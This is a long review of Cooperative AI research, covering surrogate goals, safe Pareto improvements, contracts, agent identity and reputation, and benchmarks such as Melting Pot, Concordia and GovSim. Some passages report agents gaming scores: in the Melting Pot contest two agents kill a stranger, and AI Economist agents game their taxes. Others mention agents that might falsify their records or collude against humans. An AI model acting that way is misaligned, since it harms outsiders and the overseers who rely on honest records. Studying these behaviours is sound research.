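Tobias Baumann proposed surrogate goals in 2017. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) illustrate the idea in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. In their example, Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative advertising against Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob has an AI agent that makes decisions for him, and he instructs it to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertising. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, which costs her the same and is just as likely to work. If the agent refuses and she burns the money, Bob loses nothing.

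Alice must believe that the agent really cares whether money is burned. She also has no particular reason to prefer the new threat, so Bob might make the agent slightly less likely to give in to the old one. Surrogate goals could also invite more threats, because someone who would never spread false rumours might be willing to burn money. Carrying out the original threat would be immoral in 69 of the 101 scenarios that Oesterheld and colleagues wrote, so this complication is fairly common.

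They used these scenarios to test whether models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, would respond to both kinds of threat in the same way. Explaining the surrogate goal in a prompt worked poorly. Further training worked much better, as did a three-step method in which the model detected a surrogate threat, translated it into an ordinary one, and answered the translation in a fresh conversation. The fresh conversation matters because a model may be less likely to give in if its context shows that the threat is harmless.

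The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. In situations where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' decisions by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 points for further training. But the models could only give in or refuse, and it's much less clear what the matching response would be if Bob's agent could also run its own advertisements.

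### A safer version of the same dispute

A surrogate goal is a special case of a safe Pareto improvement, an idea that Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2022. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. It is safe if this holds no matter how the parties would otherwise have behaved. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken, a game in which two players crash if neither gives way.

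| | Player 2 dares | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| **Player 1 swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

Player 2 would never choose to concede, because swerving always gives a higher payoff. The players may also be unable to agree on a compromise. If each is confident that the other will swerve, each expects a payoff of 5, but no outcome gives them a combined payoff of 10.

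The players can agree to play a substitute game. Each writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and they commit in advance to act on the result as follows.

| | Player 2 writes "dare" | Player 2 writes "swerve" |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 writes "dare"** | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| **Player 1 writes "swerve"** | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

If only Player 1 writes "dare", Player 1 dares, Player 2 concedes, and Player 1 gives 3 of the resulting 8 to Player 2. If both write "dare", they crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve, for an average of −2 each. Every result is at least as good for both players as the matching result in the original game.

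Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the reward for daring shrinks in the same proportion as the risk. In both games, daring is worthwhile only if the other player's chance of daring is below one in six, so the milder crash should not encourage recklessness. This assumes that agents play both games the same way, but agents that respond to wording as well as payoffs might not.

The main objection is that there may be many safe improvements, and the players have to agree on one. This is another bargaining problem, and it can fail like the first. In randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments between the players made safe improvements much more common but generally made it harder to choose between them.

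*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), by DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, offers a partial answer. In the paper, players use programs that renegotiate when they would otherwise reach a wasteful outcome. Under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player can secure at least the lowest payoff it would get in any efficient outcome, without agreeing on a particular improvement beforehand. In Chicken without the option to concede, that minimum would be 1 instead of −9.

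Clifton's agenda is more clearly linked to this later work than most of the 2020 proposals are to the work that followed them. Clifton co-wrote the papers on renegotiation and on surrogate goals in language models, and the Center on Long-Term Risk paid for part of the experiments. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) also cites the agenda.

### Whether agents should be able to bind themselves

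The case for stronger commitments is that self-interested agents do badly without them. The models that Tewolde and colleagues tested achieved almost none of the possible gains from cooperation until they had some device to support it. Withholding such devices from AI agents would not get rid of threats, since people already make threats without special software. The best defences against threats, surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements, also depend on credible commitments.

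The argument against commitment is that the gains may go to whoever commits first, and that a threat somebody carries out can do far more harm than a missed deal. Hammond and colleagues' 2025 report listed commitment among its risk factors.

Commitments that need everyone's consent look safer than unilateral ones, because a party can refuse a bad contract. They may also work better. Tewolde and colleagues cite a 2005 proof by Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie that unilateral promises of payment do not produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the board game, Wyse and colleagues found that code contracts about squares raised the weaker player's reward by 68% when only one player needed help, and did not significantly change the stronger player's reward.

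Consent offers less protection when one side has little choice. In the same unequal games, when contracts covered final points instead of squares, only one player received anything from the other in 39% of cases. A victim of blackmail may also sign a contract willingly, because refusing would be worse.

The parties' consent does not protect outsiders, and Tewolde and colleagues warn that their devices could help agents collude. Courts deal with some of these problems by refusing to enforce contracts signed under duress or agreements to fix prices. A contract that runs automatically as code has no such exceptions unless someone writes them in.

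## Institutions

People keep most of their agreements without a court order, partly because the surrounding rules and habits make keeping them worthwhile. Institutions of this kind are the fourth capability in the Cooperative AI agenda, and Dafoe and colleagues divided them by whether a central authority runs them.

In a centralised institution, an authority sets the rules, as when a port authority charges haulage firms for unused slots. Decentralised institutions have no such authority. They include conventions, which are shared habits that help when interests agree, such as driving on the left, and norms, which are informal rules that a group enforces with approval and punishment. For example, the haulage firms might refuse to swap slots with any firm that grabs too many. Informal rules can later become formal. Users of a file-sharing network may refuse to share with people who never share,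 and its designers can then build that rule into the software.

A central authority often lacks the information it needs. Suppose one slot is left, worth 10 to Firm A and 7 to Firm B. If the port asked the firms how much they value the slot, both would exaggerate, as in the cheap-talk example. The port can instead sell the slot to the highest bidder at the second-highest bid, so A wins and pays 7. A firm's bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays, so neither firm can gain by bidding more or less than the slot is worth to it. Mechanism design is the study of rules like this one. The rule can still fail if the firms collude, since A would pay nothing if B agreed to bid zero.

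Reputation systems, such as the ratings on eBay, can exist with or without a central authority. Dafoe and colleagues asked which kinds work best, and how mixed groups of people and machines make and enforce norms. They also suggested that people could decide what an institution should achieve and let an AI system design it. The resulting institution might perform better but be harder to understand, and they asked how much of a simple election's appeal comes from everyone being able to see how it works.

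| Problem | What it involves | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Norms | Agents that learn, follow and enforce informal rules | Reframed |
| Mechanisms | Rules that make honesty and cooperation worthwhile | Continued elsewhere |
| Trust and reputation | Records that help strangers decide whom to deal with | Reframed |
| Institutions designed by AI | Learning systems that choose the rules | Reframed |

Economists had studied mechanism design for decades and would have continued without the agenda. The grade for norms is tentative because some researchers kept studying simulated agents in much the original way.

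### Agents that learn to punish

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) put agents in a simulated world where they could punish one another with a "zapping" beam. Every agent could see who had zapped whom, and who had passed up the chance. Each agent learned from this public record to predict which behaviour the group would punish, and the researchers gave it a built-in motive to punish the same behaviour. An agent's colour changed with its recent conduct, so others could judge that conduct without having seen it.

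In two collective-action problems, these agents developed norms that reduced free-riding and raised the average agent's reward. Patterns of punishment that arose by chance early in training grew because agents joined in punishing whatever the group already punished. The norm the group settled on therefore depended partly on chance and wasn't always the best one available.

Related work studied how agents learn the rules. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) proposed that even pointless rules can help a group by giving agents more practice at punishing violations. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), agents inferred the rules without any punishment, which left open why a selfish agent would obey them.

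Norms of this kind did not carry over to deployed agents, mainly because nobody controls all of those agents. Vinitsky and colleagues could give every agent the motive to punish, but a firm could omit that motive from its own agent and leave the burden of punishing to others, as the Diplomacy agents might have learned to do. Deployed agents also lack a shared record of punishments. Vinitsky and colleagues pointed out that companies can publish such a record without revealing their agents' private goals, and that people can contribute to it by honking at a bad driver or leaving a one-star review.

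### A planner that sets taxes

The best-known learned authority is the AI Economist, developed at Salesforce. Dafoe and colleagues cited its first version as an example of AI designing an institution. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, described a simulated economy in which agents with different skills gather materials, trade and build houses. An AI planner sets income tax rates at the start of each of ten simulated years and shares the revenue equally among the agents. Each agent tries to maximise

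(C^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) − L,

where C is its money, L is the total labour it has done, and η sets how quickly extra money loses its value. In one version, the planner tries to maximise equality multiplied by productivity. It can see the agents' trades but not their skills.

Training can be unstable because the planner and the agents learn at the same time, and each keeps changing the problem the other faces. Zheng and colleagues therefore introduced labour costs and taxes gradually and exposed the agents to highly random tax rates before the planner began to optimise.

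They compared the planner with a well-known tax formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. In a simple economy where everyone makes one decision, the planner set nearly the same rates as the formula. In the longer simulation with four agents, it achieved a 12% better balance between equality and productivity than the formula, even though the agents learned to game their taxes. An earlier version of the work, *The AI Economist* (2020), reported 47% more equality and 11% less productivity than in an economy without taxes.

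Zheng and colleagues wrote that their conclusions were not meant for any real economy. A follow-up, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), called itself a proof of concept and did not endorse its policies for use in practice. The planner also compared billions of designs, and no government could try that many on its citizens. Most importantly, the simulation gave the planner its power to tax. Agents that belong to different companies have no planner with that power, and their owners would first have to agree to create one.

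*TaxAgent* (2025) replaced the learned planner with a language model and also reported better results than Saez's formula. That economy was simulated too.

### Finding out whose agent it is

Once companies sold agents that could shop and sign up for services, researchers faced the more basic problem of identifying whom an agent acts for. A port that wants to charge a firm for unused slots must first know which firm's agent booked them. Hadfield and Koh (2025) pointed out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that human markets have long depended on official identities. In ancient Athens, for example, only registered citizens could own land or use the courts to enforce contracts. Companies must still register before they can sue or be sued, but AI agents have no comparable system.

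Hadfield and Koh described two ways to assign legal liability for an AI agent's actions. The first is to register each agent to a person or company that is liable for everything the agent does. However, courts rarely hold people liable for acts they could not foresee or prevent, and an owner who tells an agent to "go make $1 million" can foresee little of what it will do. The second is to treat the agent as a legal person, like a corporation. The agent would then need its own assets, because otherwise someone who won a case against it could collect nothing.

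Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, proposed a wider set of tools outside the agents, though each tool has its own weakness. They likened these tools to traffic lights and speed cameras, and training an agent to behave well to teaching people to drive.

| Tool | What it would do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Identity binding | Link an agent to a person or company | Loss of privacy, including for whistleblowers |
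| Certification | Vouch for an agent's safeguards or abilities | Certifiers may not check properly |
| Incident reporting | Let people and agents report harm | Floods of false reports |
| Rollbacks | Reverse an agent's actions | Careless owners, and harm that cannot be undone |

An owner would not always have to reveal its name. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and disclose it only when something goes wrong, much as internet providers can identify a customer for a criminal investigation. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a way to trace agents without registering them all in advance. Investigators plant a marker (a distinctive phrase or idea) in material the agent will read, and the company that runs the agent searches its records for the marker. Simple phrases almost always worked when the owner wasn't trying to hide. Subtler markers are meant for owners who are trying to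 hide, because filtering out these markers also makes the agent worse at its task.

Reputation depends on identity as well. Suppose an honest deal earns an agent 2 and a dishonest one earns 5, but nobody will deal with a known cheat. An agent that expects ten more deals after this one would gain 3 by cheating and lose 20, so it stays honest. But if its owner can replace it with a new agent for 1, and others will deal with newcomers, cheating and starting again earns 4 per deal. That is more than the 2 from an honest deal, so a bad record no longer deters cheating.

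Even with secure identities, it isn't obvious how much an agent's record should contain. Hadfield and Koh asked whether an agent that once broke a contract by accident should stay on a blacklist forever. Long records help deter cheating, but they can send all the business to a few agents that built good histories early. Agents might also erase or falsify their records. Hadfield and Koh cite a 2025 model by Harry Pei in which cooperation always breaks down if long-lived agents can do this.

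*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) suggests making reputation a collection of digital certificates. A marketplace could sign a certificate that an agent had completed a sale, and a later buyer could verify the signature but would still have to trust the marketplace. Regulators could revoke the certificates of agents that broke the rules, or even ban trade with unregistered agents. Everyone could see this punishment, as in the simulated world with the beam. Joel Leibo co-wrote both papers and the Cooperative AI agenda.

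Tomašev and colleagues also worried about fairness, since people with more capable agents tend to get better deals. They proposed giving each user the same budget of a special currency, which their agents would spend in auctions for shared resources such as computing power. Equal budgets would help, but a better agent might still bid more cleverly.

### How two agents talk

Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), introduced in April 2025, lets agents from different companies work together over the ordinary web. If the port used it, a booking would go roughly as follows:

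1. The port's agent publishes an "agent card", a file that lists its skills, its web address and how to log in.
2. Firm A's agent reads the card, logs in and asks for a slot.
3. The port's agent opens a numbered task and asks for anything missing, such as the lorry's arrival time.
4. It reports progress and sends back a confirmation.

Neither agent has to reveal its memory, tools or code. This protects business secrets but rules out promises that depend on reading the other agent's program.

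In the agenda's terms, A2A is a convention, because both sides gain from using the same format. It helps much less where their interests conflict. The port can check that Firm A's agent has a valid login, but the protocol provides no record of whether the firm usually turns up, and no penalty or appeal if it doesn't. An agent card describes what an agent offers without proving that the agent does it well. Tomašev and colleagues regard protocols like A2A as necessary but insufficient for large markets, which also need reliable authentication and billing. Google announced a separate payments protocol in September 2025, in which users sign a digital record of what their agent may buy. Reputation and disputes are harder to standardise, because the parties have to agree on who behaved badly.

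### Contracts without a middleman

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, wants agents to make secure agreements without going through a shared platform, and has put nearly £50 million into its *Scaling Trust* programme. The programme's thesis, *Scaling Trust* (2026), separates coordination from intelligence and alignment, and argues that researchers can make progress on coordination even with "stupid" and "misaligned" agents.

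Under the plan, an agent would work out its user's security needs, negotiate a common policy with the other side, choose or design a protocol to enforce it, and give its user evidence of what happened. For example, a lender's agent might prove that it had deleted a customer's financial history after making a decision, or a delivery van's agent might pay residents' agents a small pollution fee to enter their street. The second case is harder because cryptography alone can't establish where the van went or how much it polluted, so ARIA is also funding research on how agents can verify events in the physical world.

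Researchers will test their agents in an Arena, a small physical economy in the UK where agents run organisations and sell real products. Judges will score agents on completing tasks and following their security policies, while rival teams try to make them fail. ARIA planned to open the Arena in the third quarter of 2026 but now expects to do so in early 2027.

ARIA's plan is decentralised in the 2020 agenda's sense, but it relies more on security than on norms. Between November 2025 and February 2026, ARIA dropped AI game theory as a core part of its own research agenda and added work on agents that design their own security protocols. ARIA acknowledges that agents skilled in cryptography might use that skill to collude against humans. One exploratory project is closer to the hope in the 2020 agenda that AI could design institutions. Samuele Marro and colleagues studied whether language-model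 agents that don't trust each other can design, negotiate and follow their own rules (described in ARIA's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*).

### What markets and existing law can supply

Researchers may not need to design all this, because businesses already have reasons to build much of it. Ride-hailing companies verify drivers because passengers would otherwise stay away, and private firms sell escrow services, which hold a buyer's money until the seller delivers. Hadfield and Koh note that merchants created their own institutions, including guilds, long before modern regulators existed. Courts also enforce contracts, and American law lets customers dispute fraudulent card payments.

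This objection is strongest for services that a company can charge for, such as payments, and weaker for certification, since a buyer may want a certificate because it misleads others. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. A 2009 study by Benjamin Edelman found that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than sites without one. Companies can also profit from keeping their systems incompatible. A restaurant can't move its Yelp reviews to Google, and an agent's good record might be just as hard to move. Courts can't do much until somebody has traced the agent to its owner.

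Markets do worst at supplying public goods, which benefit people whether or not they contributed to them. Suppose 50 firms run similar agents. A firm that reports a failure loses 3 units of value through bad publicity, but the report is worth 0.2 units to every firm, including the one reporting, because all of them can avoid the same mistake. Each report is worth 10 units in total, but the reporting firm loses 2.8 overall. If every firm reported one failure, each would gain 7, but none has a reason to start. This is another social dilemma, so the firms would need an institution to get the information that their other institutions depend on.

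Governments could require reports, or keep them confidential, as aviation does, so that reporting does less harm to the firm. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, similarly expects market forces to solve some multi-agent safety problems and miss others. Public bodies can also choose badly, and a poor standard is hard to replace once everyone uses it. For example, the system that routes internet traffic between networks still relies largely on unverified claims from each network about which addresses it can reach. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider trying to block YouTube at home accidentally took it down worldwide, and networks have since been slow to adopt a more secure version of the system.

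## How cooperation is measured: from game worlds to language models

To test whether a norm or a contract helps AI agents cooperate, researchers need a way to measure cooperation. Dafoe and colleagues asked for training environments in which cooperative abilities are "crucial to success, non-trivial, learnable, and measurable". They especially wanted mixed-motive environments, unlike chess or Hanabi.

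The private codes in Hanabi had also shown the danger of testing agents only with their training partners. In 2021, multi-agent reinforcement learning still had no widely accepted set of tests with unfamiliar partners.

### Melting Pot

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) proposed a set of tests. Joel Leibo and Thore Graepel co-wrote both this paper and the earlier Cooperative AI agenda. Each test, called a scenario, combines a small game world with its own map and rules (the substrate) and a set of agents that the designers train in advance to behave in a particular way (the background population). Developers can train their own agents in the substrate for as long as they like, but those agents meet the background population only in the test.

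Leibo and colleagues compared this to making self-driving cars. The company doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic, so they must handle both. In "visitor" scenarios, the tested agents are outnumbered and must adapt to other agents' habits. In "resident" scenarios, they are the majority and must keep cooperating when strangers arrive. The first version also had scenarios in which every player was a copy of the same agent, which exposed agents that relied on others to do part of the work.

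The main score is

total reward of the tested agents / number of tested agents,

which the designers rescale so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1.

One substrate, Clean Up, has seven players who collect apples worth 1 point each. The apples grow faster when a nearby river is clean, and stop growing when it is too polluted. Players must leave the orchard to clean the river, so each would rather someone else did it. They can also zap one another out of the game for 50 steps. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes several scenarios for Clean Up, including the following three.

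| Tested agents | Background agents | A good response |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 that do plenty of cleaning and never object to free-riders | Eat apples, because the river is already clean |
| 4 | 3 that eat apples and never clean | Clean together, so that apples grow faster than the free-riders can eat them |
| 6 | 1 that cleans only when at least two others do | Have at least two agents clean, so that it joins in |

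An agent that always cleans wastes its time in the first scenario, and one that never cleans ruins the other two. To do well in all three, an agent has to notice what the others are doing and adjust.

The first version of Melting Pot had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios, and version 2.0 had more than 50 substrates and more than 250 scenarios. The designers trained several standard kinds of agent for a billion steps each. In most substrates, these agents beat random play but still had a lot of room for improvement. In Clean Up, only agents trained to maximise the group's average reward did significantly better than random, but in many other substrates they did worse than selfish agents. Some had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them.

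The rescaled scores can be misleading. In a substrate called Coins, none of the agents learned to cooperate, but their scores looked high because random play did so badly. In one kitchen scenario, the random agent beat every trained agent because it stayed out of the way of the competent cooks.

### The contest and its winner

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reported on a 2023 public competition that used four of the substrates and attracted more than 600 participants. Twenty-three teams reached the final evaluation, which used 51 scenarios they had not seen, and eight teams beat the best earlier result.

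The winning team wrote fixed rules by hand for each substrate, including a way to tell its own agents from strangers, rather than training its agents to cooperate. High-scoring teams often left the background agents badly off. In one recorded game, two tested agents killed the only stranger and then divided the territory.

The scoring rule encouraged this because it did not count what happened to strangers. Suppose two tested agents and one stranger share land worth 90 points. If all three divide it equally, the tested agents score 30 each. If the tested agents get rid of the stranger, they score 45 each. The 2020 agenda had described this danger of exclusion, and here excluding the stranger raised the agents' scores on a test of cooperation.

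In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) later estimated the abilities behind each team's results. The top entries were more likely to score well in scenarios that didn't require prosocial skills, and some lower-ranked entries were better at cooperating. Trivedi and colleagues concluded that future contests should use several measures of welfare and not let a team win by excelling in only a few worlds.

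### Why attention moved

Melting Pot agents start with almost no knowledge. They receive a small grid of coloured pixels and have to learn that apples are worth collecting. What they learn in one substrate doesn't transfer to another, so each new substrate needs another long training run. A language model has already been trained on text about promises, fairness and fishing quotas. A researcher can describe a new situation to it in a few paragraphs, and can test a dozen models without training any of them.

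The clearest evidence of the shift comes from the contests. Trivedi and colleagues announced that many of the same organisers would run a successor contest with language-model agents, and *The Concordia Contest*, its proposal, presented it as building on Melting Pot. In the final report, *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) wrote that language models had shifted the field's interest away from agents that learn to cooperate from scratch. These sources all come from one research community, and some researchers outside it still train small agents, as in the 2026 work on mutual extortion. But that community built Melting Pot, so the agenda's request for good environments counts as reframed.

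### Concordia

Concordia is a framework for simulated worlds made of text, which Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest* (2024) compares to tabletop role-playing games. Each agent writes what it wants to do, and a "game master" decides what happens and tells the players. The contest used five kinds of situation:

- Friends choose which pub to visit, although they prefer different ones and some pubs close unexpectedly.
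- Fruit merchants haggle over prices.
- Workers decide whether to strike for higher wages or keep earning while others strike.
- Two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders.
- Contestants on a reality show play classic games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, with time to talk between rounds.

Twenty-five teams submitted agents. All the agents used the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so that richer teams could not buy a better one. The teams wrote only the surrounding code, such as code for memory and calculation. As in Melting Pot, the final scenarios and some of the other players were new to the agents.

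The average score was 0.426, on a scale where 0 and 1 were the lowest and highest scores possible in each scenario. Only five agents did significantly better than a simple "rational" agent the organisers used for comparison. Scores fell by 10 to 20 percentage points in scenarios that called for abilities such as persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour.

These results are a poor guide to what language models can do now. Gemma 2 was a cheap model even in 2024, and it sometimes produced irrelevant text. Several teams also said their agents had done much better in the practice scenarios, so they may have tuned their code too closely to those, as the Melting Pot teams had.

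### Sharing a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced a simpler test called GovSim. Five copies of a language model share a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each month, they privately choose how much to catch, then see what everyone caught and talk. The remaining stock then doubles, up to the 100-tonne limit. If it falls below 5 tonnes, the fish die out. The aim is to prevent this for 12 months.

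The group can safely catch 50 tonnes a month from a full lake, or 10 each. If everyone takes 12 instead, 40 tonnes remain and grow to 80. After the second month's catch, 20 remain and grow to 40, and in the third month the agents empty the lake. Each agent still has a reason to take too much. Once the catch passes 50 tonnes, an agent that takes an extra tonne gains all of it, while the group loses 2 tonnes the following month and the agent's own share of that loss is only 0.4 tonnes.

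Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each of three settings that used the same mathematics: the lake, a shared pasture and a polluted river.

| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 of 15 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7 of 15 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 of 15 |
| Qwen-110B | 3 of 15 |
| GPT-4 | 1 of 15 |
| Eight others, including Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B | 0 of 15 each |

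Most of the weaker models destroyed the resource in the first month. The stronger models overused it by 22% more when they could not communicate. Cooperation also broke down more often when a greedy newcomer joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, with the number of surviving runs falling from 8 to 5.

Piatti and colleagues then gave the agents a version of the question "What if everybody did that?" by adding a sentence that said the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. With this sentence, the resource lasted four months longer on average. They took this as support for a theory of moral reasoning, but the sentence also told the agents the sustainable limit, so some of the gain may have come from the agents not having to calculate it.

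Newer models seem to do better, though the closest comparison uses a modified game. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a fishery where each agent needed 7 units of fish per round to survive. In 29 of the 40 runs with plenty of fish, the fishery lasted all 12 rounds with at least one agent still active. Nobody starved in 21 of those runs.

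Rehm also let agents write laws as short computer programs, vote on them and live under them. With plenty of fish, the number of runs in which nobody starved rose from 21 to 30 of 40, but the gain was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Laws hardly helped in another version, where the lake shrank until it could feed only four of the five agents. Somebody starved or the lake collapsed in 39 of those 40 runs. Agents often proposed laws that would expel a member, then voted them down. In a controlled test, 8% of votes favoured such a law when the ballot named the agent who would have to leave at once, compared with 55% when the removal would come later and the ballot did not show the law's effects.

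Bad arithmetic explains only part of the remaining failures. In 2024, models that were better at working out sustainable catches also made the resource last longer. But *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5 and o3, in a similar game and found that this link had weakened. Some models, such as o4-mini, answered nearly all the questions correctly on several reasoning tests but still depleted the resource sooner than others.

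### Repeated games

Other researchers used standard two-player games, which are easy to run and to compare with human experiments. An early example is *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), by Elif Akata and colleagues. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that GPT-4 was especially unforgiving in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. If its partner defected once, GPT-4 defected for the rest of the game, even if the partner went back to cooperating. GPT-4 could also predict its partner's moves but did not use those predictions when choosing its own. It coordinated better when it had to predict the partner's move first.

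Newer models have changed in different directions, so it is hard to say whether they are better. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play 38 games against each other and against fixed strategies. The ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma had the same payoffs as the earlier game between programs: 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects.

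| Model | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% |

Affonso described a steep decline in cooperation across OpenAI's model generations and a rise across Google's. The decline is not clear-cut, because it compares small models of different sizes, and the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated almost as often as GPT-4o Mini. But the figures show that a company could replace its agent with a newer model and get very different behaviour, though the models differed much less in games of pure coordination or competition.

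A higher cooperation rate isn't always better for the agent's owner. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine, then defected every time in round ten, when its partner could no longer retaliate. Against a partner that always cooperates, defecting only in the last round earns 32 points instead of 30 and leaves the partner with 27. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, compared with a typical 10 to 20% for people in similar experiments. Whether cooperating in the last round is a virtue or a failure to serve the owner depends on whose welfare the test is supposed to measure.

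Cooperation can also depend on settings unrelated to the payoffs. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how many past rounds a model could see. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time with one round of history and 25% of the time with 80 rounds when it answered without reasoning first. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated every time in both cases. A single cooperation rate for a model may therefore be a poor predictor of how an agent with a longer memory would behave.

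### Cooperation across generations

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes, a co-author of the 2020 agenda, studied whether groups of agents become more cooperative over time. They used the Donor Game, in which one agent can give up some of its resources and the recipient gets twice that amount. Donors can't count on recipients to return the favor, so giving benefits them only if other agents hear about it and reward it.

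After each generation, the richer half of the agents survived. New agents replaced the rest and wrote their own strategies after reading advice from the survivors. Over ten generations, donations rose among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those based on GPT-4o. Gemini 1.5 agents did not improve reliably.

These changes may not have come from selection. Each new agent rewrites the advice it receives, and a model that tends to write generous-sounding advice could make each version a little more generous, even if generous agents were no more likely to survive. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledged this possibility. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) addresses it in a different game by adding a comparison group without selection. Its agents also aren't given the market's rules, so they can't plan around them.

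The Donor Game study tested only models from 2024, and each group contained copies of a single model. Given Affonso's results, later models from the same companies may not rank in the same order.

### What the simulations leave out

All these tests are simpler than the situations the 2020 agenda was about, and they leave out different things.

| Test | Source of the agents' interests | What agents learn from one another | Could they already know the game? | Human players |
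|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melting Pot | Rewards in training | A great deal in training | No | No |
| Concordia contest | Roles in a story | What happens in that story | In part | No |
| GovSim | Instructions | What happens in that run | Yes | No |
| Repeated games | Instructions and payoffs | What happens in that game | Yes | In some tests |
| Donor Game | Instructions | Advice from earlier generations | Yes | No |

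A Melting Pot agent learns to pursue its reward over a billion steps of training. A language model in a fishing simulation acts as a fisher because its prompt assigns that role, and the role can have only a weak influence on its behavior. In Rehm's experiments, one sentence of framing could raise agents' support for their own removal from 2.5% to 91%, so such tests partly measure the effect of the prompt.

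Assigning interests to the agents is realistic, since deployed agents also get their goals from instructions. But these simulations leave out the agent's principal. A haulage firm that keeps losing slots at the port will rewrite its agent's instructions or buy a different agent. The Donor Game imitates some of this pressure by removing the poorer agents, but most of the other tests give every agent the same instructions and keep them fixed.

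Agents also learn less in the newer tests. Melting Pot agents trained together long enough that they could develop conventions nobody had planned. Most of the language-model agents learn only from what they read during a game, and they carry nothing over to the next one. That may be enough for some purposes, since the 2026 work on mutual extortion found that agents can shape each other's behavior without any change to their weights. But it makes these tests less suitable for studying how a norm forms over a long time.

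Memory of the training data is a harder problem. Models have read many explanations of the Prisoner's Dilemma, including the argument for defecting in the last round. Affonso replaced "cooperate" and "defect" with randomly chosen letters but kept the usual textbook payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and a model could recognise the game from those alone. Recall doesn't fully explain the results in GovSim, though. Models did worse with the shared pasture than with the lake, even though the pasture, from Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay, is the most famous example of the tragedy of the commons.

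Defenders of these tests can also point out that people legitimately learn to cooperate from stories and other people's experience, and that a deployed agent will have the same background knowledge as the model in the test. But business deals rarely look like textbook games, so an agent that has memorised the right answer to a famous dilemma may not recognise the same dilemma in a shipping contract.

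Most of these tests don't include people, although much of the agenda concerned cooperation between humans and machines. Dafoe and colleagues had mentioned self-driving cars that did well with other autonomous vehicles but struggled with assertive human drivers. Affonso compared models with averages from earlier experiments on people, which doesn't show how a model and a person would treat each other. Piatti and colleagues designed GovSim so that people could join, but left including them for later work.

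They defended the game's simplicity, arguing that it lets researchers change one thing at a time and that free conversation already makes the game more realistic than most laboratory games. Agapiou and colleagues argued more broadly that without simulated societies, researchers who build more capable agents may learn about the social effects only after release. Vallinder and Hughes similarly suggested running tests like theirs to catch a gradual loss of cooperation, but warned that some cooperation is harmful. They wanted agents that cooperate when it benefits society and refuse to collude against it. A score that counts only the players' own gains can't show whether their cooperation helps or harms society.

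Simulations are more informative when agents fail than when they succeed. If a model empties a lake in a simple game, with time to talk and nobody trying to deceive it, its developer has good reason to worry about harder cases. A model that preserves the lake, though, may just have recognised a familiar lesson. That explanation is less likely in tests that give agents ordinary work, like Anthropic's August 2026 experiments with conflicting goals.

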